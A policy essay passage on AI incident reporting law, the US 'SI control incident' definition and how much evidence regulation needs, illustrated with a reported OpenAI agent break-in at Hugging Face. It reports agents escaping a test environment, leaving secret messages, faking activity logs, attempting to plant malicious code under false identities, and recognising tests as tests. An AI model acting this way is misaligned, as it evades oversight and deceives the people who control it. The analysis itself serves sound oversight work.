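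KQED describes the exception more broadly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour and appears only in the provision on deception. A developer might still have to report an injury that an agent caused during an evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their investigation in late August. According to Mission Local's summary, METR found that agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make it considerably easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, and they became public after the state official said the threshold was not met.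 They don't settle whether the incident increased catastrophic risk, but the gap in the law may be narrower than it looked at the hearing.

The provision has a practical flaw. Before a developer can tell whether the law requires a report, it has to know whether an agent deceived it and what this implies about catastrophic risk. Finding that out would take an investigation, and in the meantime the state depends on the developer's judgement.

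The other American state laws would not have helped, because New York's was not yet enforceable and, according to Arnold and Llerena, Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same way.

The EU texts came closer. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to sending the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code expressly mentions cyberattacks, so it seems to cover the break-in. OpenAI could point out that the AI Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but that exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on a real company's systems.

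General laws that don't mention AI covered some parts of the event, and a September explainer from CNA goes through several of them. Public companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was not a public company. All 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches that expose certain personal data, but when KQED reported on the hack, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. Hacking into a company's systems can be a crime, but prosecutors would have to find a person or company with the necessary state of mind.

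The Federal Trade Commission enforces the broadest of these laws, a general clause that forbids unfair or deceptive practices. When Congress created the commission in 1914, congressional negotiators explained that they had not listed unfair practices because there was "no limit to human inventiveness in this field". Today a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The commission can therefore act before an injury occurs. CNA notes that the commission could pursue a company that hid known security weaknesses or made false claims about its safeguards. But the clause doesn't require a developer to report an escaped agent or specify who should receive such a report.

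Most of what the public knows therefore came from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face and OpenAI published statements, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. METR and Redwood Research had only the access that OpenAI allowed. Mission Local reported that the two groups' investigation covered 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, and that the groups agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. California's attorney general later opened his own investigation.

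State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The incident fits part of the bill's wording, because the agents plainly acted on their own and beyond what anyone had requested. But SB 1047 also required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection that Arnold and Llerena considered for SB 53.

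### Proposals after the break-in

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 about a month after disclosing the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, and that OpenAI was rewriting its own safety rules. None of those escapes triggered California's law either.

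Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on what a government could learn about risk from an event. They would include behaviour that developers did not expect, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. This could cover harms that are not on any list, and it would require developers to report while the facts were still uncertain. But a developer that had predicted an escape in an internal memo might argue that the event was not unexpected, so regulators would have to rely largely on the provision on failed safeguards. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators change the criteria as some kinds of event become familiar.

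Members of Congress have also proposed general clauses, according to CNA. A bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A proposed "duty of care" would require them to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar suggests basing companies' obligations on the interests that AI can threaten, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and notes that these examples "are not exhaustive".

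The care home case would fit that approach easily, because the recording affected both the widow's autonomy and her safety. A court could use those interests to judge what had happened, but they would be less useful to an engineer at the speech company before the recording first played. Somebody would first have to turn them into a procedure, as with the broad duty to protect passengers that the Federal Aviation Administration had before September 2001.

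### "Control incidents"

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and test advanced agents. Their document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

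According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by two lawyers in the National Law Review, the document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition includes only measures that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, but these can be "explicit or implicit". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

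The Hugging Face break-in meets this definition, which does not require injury, financial loss or deception. The agents left the test environment to which OpenAI had confined them, and nobody had directed them to leave. The word "implicit" also helps the definition cover events that nobody foresaw. Suppose the pharmacy chain's record-merging agent notices that a customer has stopped collecting her heart medicine and emails her employer to ask whether she is well. The chain may never have written a rule against contacting employers, but a reasonable reader would see that the email was outside the agent's task.

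The agencies' definition resembles the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, which depends on whether someone intends a chemical for a permitted purpose. Because the definition relies on the purpose for which an operator set an agent to work, it doesn't need a complete list of the ways an agent could misbehave, just as the treaty doesn't need a complete list of poisons. The examples that National Law Review mentions from the document, such as unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery, only illustrate the definition.

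A separate term, "SI control near-miss", covers events in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen. An agent's attempt to leave its test environment may well qualify if a safeguard blocks it, though the AI Incident Database would usually exclude such an event.

British tests from the same month as the break-in illustrate how many events such a definition could capture. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. He refused, and investigators found no harm. The attempt to plant code would almost certainly count under the American definition, but none of these runs would count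 under a rule that requires injury or major damage. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary products behave this way.

The definition still leaves some decisions to whoever applies it. It sets no threshold for "significant", and an operator who gave an agent vague instructions could dispute what they implied. A company might prefer to describe an embarrassing action as within the task, especially since reporting is voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under the document, organisations should first meet their existing legal duties and can then choose to share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency.

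The definition excludes some harmful events. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the document treats the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident even if the damage is identical. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company criticises this exclusion. He also objects that the practices address the organisations that train and test agents, when about half of the incidents that four AI companies had disclosed since July reached an outside party. OpenAI, for example, did not tell Australia about a breach until 84 days after it happened. The executive has a commercial interest in the subject, but the delay would be a problem for any victim trying to limit the damage.

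The definition also excludes harm by a system that does exactly what its operator wants. The care home's speech software played the message that staff told it to play, so no control failed and the software did nothing without instruction. The agencies did not intend this document to cover such cases. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering further guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Even that wording would be a poor fit for the care home case, because the staff meant well, the software worked and the message was the one they had asked for.

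## How much evidence to require before a first incident

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that AI regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also said that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. These positions are hard to combine for a harm that has never happened, because if evidence means recorded incidents, the state has to wait for the catastrophe before it can regulate.

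### What counts as evidence

That month Newsom also asked three researchers to lead a study of AI policy. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines evidence more broadly. In medicine, evidence often means randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues think the science of AI is too immature for that, so they also accept historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

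By this definition, there can still be evidence for a harm with no recorded incidents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, without waiting for an attempt at misuse, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

AI companies hold much of the relevant information, so supporters of evidence-based policy want laws that make more of it available. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies publish more about their data, safety practices, testing and effects on society. They also recommend a system for reporting harm after release, and legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Researchers need this protection because trying to get round a safeguard, even to test it, may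 break the company's terms of service.

Supporters ask for stronger evidence before a government restricts what companies can build or sell. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani and 16 others, 2024) reserved its "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy". Many also want to know the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. Without knowing that, a government might restrict a model that adds little danger and leave the main danger alone.

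### Biases in the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that the available evidence covers some harms better than others, so a government that demands a lot of it will neglect some of them.

Part of the skew comes from companies, which choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind it. Other developers could have learned from one. Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but the model may still associate that group with worse traits, which is harder to detect.

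The evidence also depends on who does the research. Western researchers tend to study fairness in terms of race and gender, so they may overlook discrimination by caste in India. Many academics have also taken money from the technology companies whose products they study. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had business ties that the article did not disclose. Several have since declared such ties in print. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

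Casper and colleagues illustrate the bias against unprecedented harm with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in January 1986. They think this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine flights without a loss are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 28 per cent per flight, so the record was weak evidence of safety. There was also evidence of danger before any shuttle was lost, because seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier shuttle flights. Engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against launching in cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

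### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

Demands for more evidence can also be a way to delay action. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also quote a 1990 paper by Fred Singer that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They present both alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which.

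The similarity is a fair warning about motives, but the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed, while the evidence for many AI harms really is thin. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused the disease in men.

The ozone layer is a closer precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected the damage. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to cut production. Spray cans were fairly easy to replace, so a prediction was enough to justify the ban. The more expensive cuts came after scientists had measured the damage.

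### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to hurry process regulation, because process regulation is how a government learns more.

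"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures to help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including government AI institutes, a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, shutdown procedures and incident reports. Most of them require developers to document something. Without such requirements, companies have a reason to avoid writing about dangers, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use an engineer's worried email in court. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures as of February 2025, and the United States only one. California and New York have since passed laws that include some of the others.

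A developer might object that process rules require too much paperwork, or that the information they produce will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome parts, and that evidence-based policy is working as it should if the information persuades legislators to go further. The first reply is less convincing for a small company that has made no such promise. A process rule can also miss the evidence it was meant to collect if it sets the wrong threshold, as California's reporting rule may have done for the Hugging Face break-in.

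The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want outside testing, disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports, and neither thinks that only past harm counts. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls the shared problem an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The main remaining dispute is how much evidence to require before imposing substantive limits.

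An "if-then" commitment is one way to set the required amount of evidence in advance. A company or government agrees that specified protections must be in place if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gives the example of a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer might then have to show that even a determined person could not get such advice from it. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does.

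This works only for a capability that somebody has thought of and can test for. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is making testing harder. A model might therefore have the capability without triggering the commitment.

### Fair notice and discretion

A government could instead use a general clause, but people need to know what a law forbids before they act, and a broad principle may not tell them.

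American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), police in Florida had arrested four people in a car for "prowling by auto" under a vagrancy ordinance. The ordinance also covered people who wandered from place to place "without any lawful purpose or object", which could include someone out for an evening walk. The Supreme Court struck it down, partly because ordinary people could not tell what it prohibited and partly because it let the police arrest almost anyone they chose.

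A law against AI products that leave anyone worse off would have both defects. The speech company could not have known whether a comforting message to a widow was illegal. A regulator could fine it and ignore a competitor that did the same thing, and it would be hard to prove the choice was unfair.

Courts usually accept vaguer wording in business regulation, where the penalties are milder and a company can ask the regulator what a provision means. This suggests that pairing a broad principle with a quick way to get a binding answer would be a partial remedy, although the speech company would still have to realise that there was something to ask about.

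### Concept creep

A broad principle can also widen over time. In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam called the gradual broadening of words for harm "concept creep". In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word has since spread to new situations, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It has also spread to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, which he calls vertical creep.

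Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has also broadened in discussions of AI. They compare this usage with the engineering tradition, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The term has spread horizontally to new kinds of harm, from systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. It has spread vertically to milder harms, so that it covers low mood and loneliness as well as death, injury and trauma.

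Existential risk is the least convincing of these examples, since extinction is harm to human health on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that concerns about existential risk also include the loss of human agency and of the ability to create value, which engineers have not traditionally treated as safety matters.

They decline to judge whether the expansion is good overall. The expansion encourages developers to look for a wider range of harms and pushes writers of safety cases to specify which harms they cover. But it has divided the field. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to also deal with discrimination and retrain laid-off workers.

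A broad concept of safety also makes tests easier to misuse. If nearly any improvement counts as safety, a company can claim a model is safer when it is only more capable, which is known as safetywashing.

Under the engineering definition, the widow's missed suppers count as harm because they affect her physical health, but her withdrawal from her friends probably doesn't count. A team that used the wider concept would have been more likely to ask about both, but it would also have had many more possible harms to consider, most of them minor, with no incident record to help it choose among them.

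### When a detailed rule is worth writing

A legislature that wants to forbid something can define it precisely in advance or leave the details to a court. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of these two approaches. Kaplow calls a command a "rule" only if lawmakers settle its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A "standard", such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets its precise content afterwards, when a judge decides whether a particular driver broke it.

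A rule such as a speed limit usually takes more effort to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out the right speed. A standard usually takes more effort to use, because every driver has to guess what a judge would decide and the judge has to decide each case afresh. Writing a rule is therefore worth the effort when the conduct is frequent, while a standard suits conduct that is rare or varied.

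Suppose a rule about copied voices would cost $300,000 more to write than a standard but would save $100 in legal advice and enforcement each time it applied. The rule would recover its extra cost after 3,000 cases. If the conduct has only a 5 per cent chance of ever occurring, and would occur 3,000 times if it did, the expected number of cases is 150 and the expected saving is $15,000. On cost alone, the legislature should use a standard.

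The choice between a general clause and a detailed rule depends on how often the conduct occurs, not how often the harm does, even though unrecorded harms seem to favour general clauses. Care homes might play copied voices thousands of times every evening before anyone connected the voices with missed meals. AI systems repeat the same actions so often that a detailed rule could soon justify the work of writing it, provided that somebody knew what to put in it.

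Rules also don't have to be narrow. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. The rule "No copied voice without the speaker's written consent" is short and covers many uses, yet a company can tell in advance whether it complies.

Severe harm strengthens the case for a rule even when the conduct is rare. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. Under a standard, a court may not decide what the law requires until after the first disaster. The threat of damages may not deter companies much either, because a company that can pay at most $1 billion has no more to lose from a $50 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. So a legislature that can describe a severe harm has good reason to write a rule before it happens, and can keep a standard for harms it cannot yet describe.

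### Acting before and after, in numbers

Suppose a state is considering safeguards for AI agents that run waterworks. No agent has ever contaminated a water supply. The state can require safeguards now or wait for a first incident, and it compares the expected costs over ten years. All the figures are invented:

- There is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. If it is, there will be one incident every January from the fourth year until effective safeguards are in place.
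- Each incident costs $500 million.
- Safeguards cost $20 million a year, including the value of harmless actions that they block.
- Safeguards designed now have a 50 per cent chance of working, because the designers have to guess what will go wrong. Safeguards designed after an incident always work.
- A new law takes two years after the first incident, the delay that the Transformer article assumes, and comes just in time to prevent the third.

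If the state acts now, it pays $200 million for ten years of safeguards. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real and the safeguards fail, in which case two incidents together cost $1 billion before the state corrects the safeguards. That risk adds $50 million to the expected cost, for a total of $250 million.

If the state waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real, in which case it pays $1 billion for two incidents and $100 million for five years of safeguards. With a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, the expected cost of waiting is $110 million, so waiting is cheaper.

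The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Act now ($ million) | Wait ($ million) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 110 | Wait |
| The chance that the danger is real is 20% | 300 | 220 | Wait |
| Safeguards designed now always work | 200 | 110 | Wait |
| A new law takes four years | 300 | 206 | Wait |
| Safeguards cost $2 million a year | 70 | 101 | Act now |
| Each incident costs $5 billion | 700 | 1,010 | Act now |

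The size of the loss is the assumption most likely to reverse the result. Acting becomes the cheaper option once an incident costs more than $1.9 billion, and a disaster could cost far more. The result also reverses if the probability is above 33 per cent or if safeguards are cheap enough. The effect of cheap safeguards supports Casper and colleagues' case for process rules, although a reporting requirement prevents incidents only if somebody acts on the reports.

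Irreversible harm removes the main advantage of waiting, which is that the state learns from the first incident. Suppose the first incident would permanently poison the region's only aquifer, at a cost of $50 billion. A better law two years later would come too late to protect it. Waiting would then have an expected cost of $5 billion. Acting would have an expected cost of $2.7 billion, with $200 million for the safeguards and $2.5 billion for the 5 per cent chance that they fail and the aquifer is lost.

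The 10 per cent probability is the hardest figure to defend, because a record with no incidents can give at most an upper limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of such estimates, object in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions" of the risk from highly advanced AI. The state can partly avoid the problem by calculating how high the probability would have to be for action to be worth its cost, which is 0.8 per cent for the aquifer. Officials who disagree about the exact probability might still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

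Anyone can abuse the same arithmetic by imagining a loss large enough to make almost any precaution look worthwhile, but the result also depends on how likely the safeguards are to work. If nobody understands how an agent might poison the aquifer, safeguards designed now might have a 1 per cent chance of preventing it instead of 50 per cent. They would then be worth their cost only if the probability of the danger were above 40 per cent, and the state would do better to spend the money on finding out how the harm could happen.
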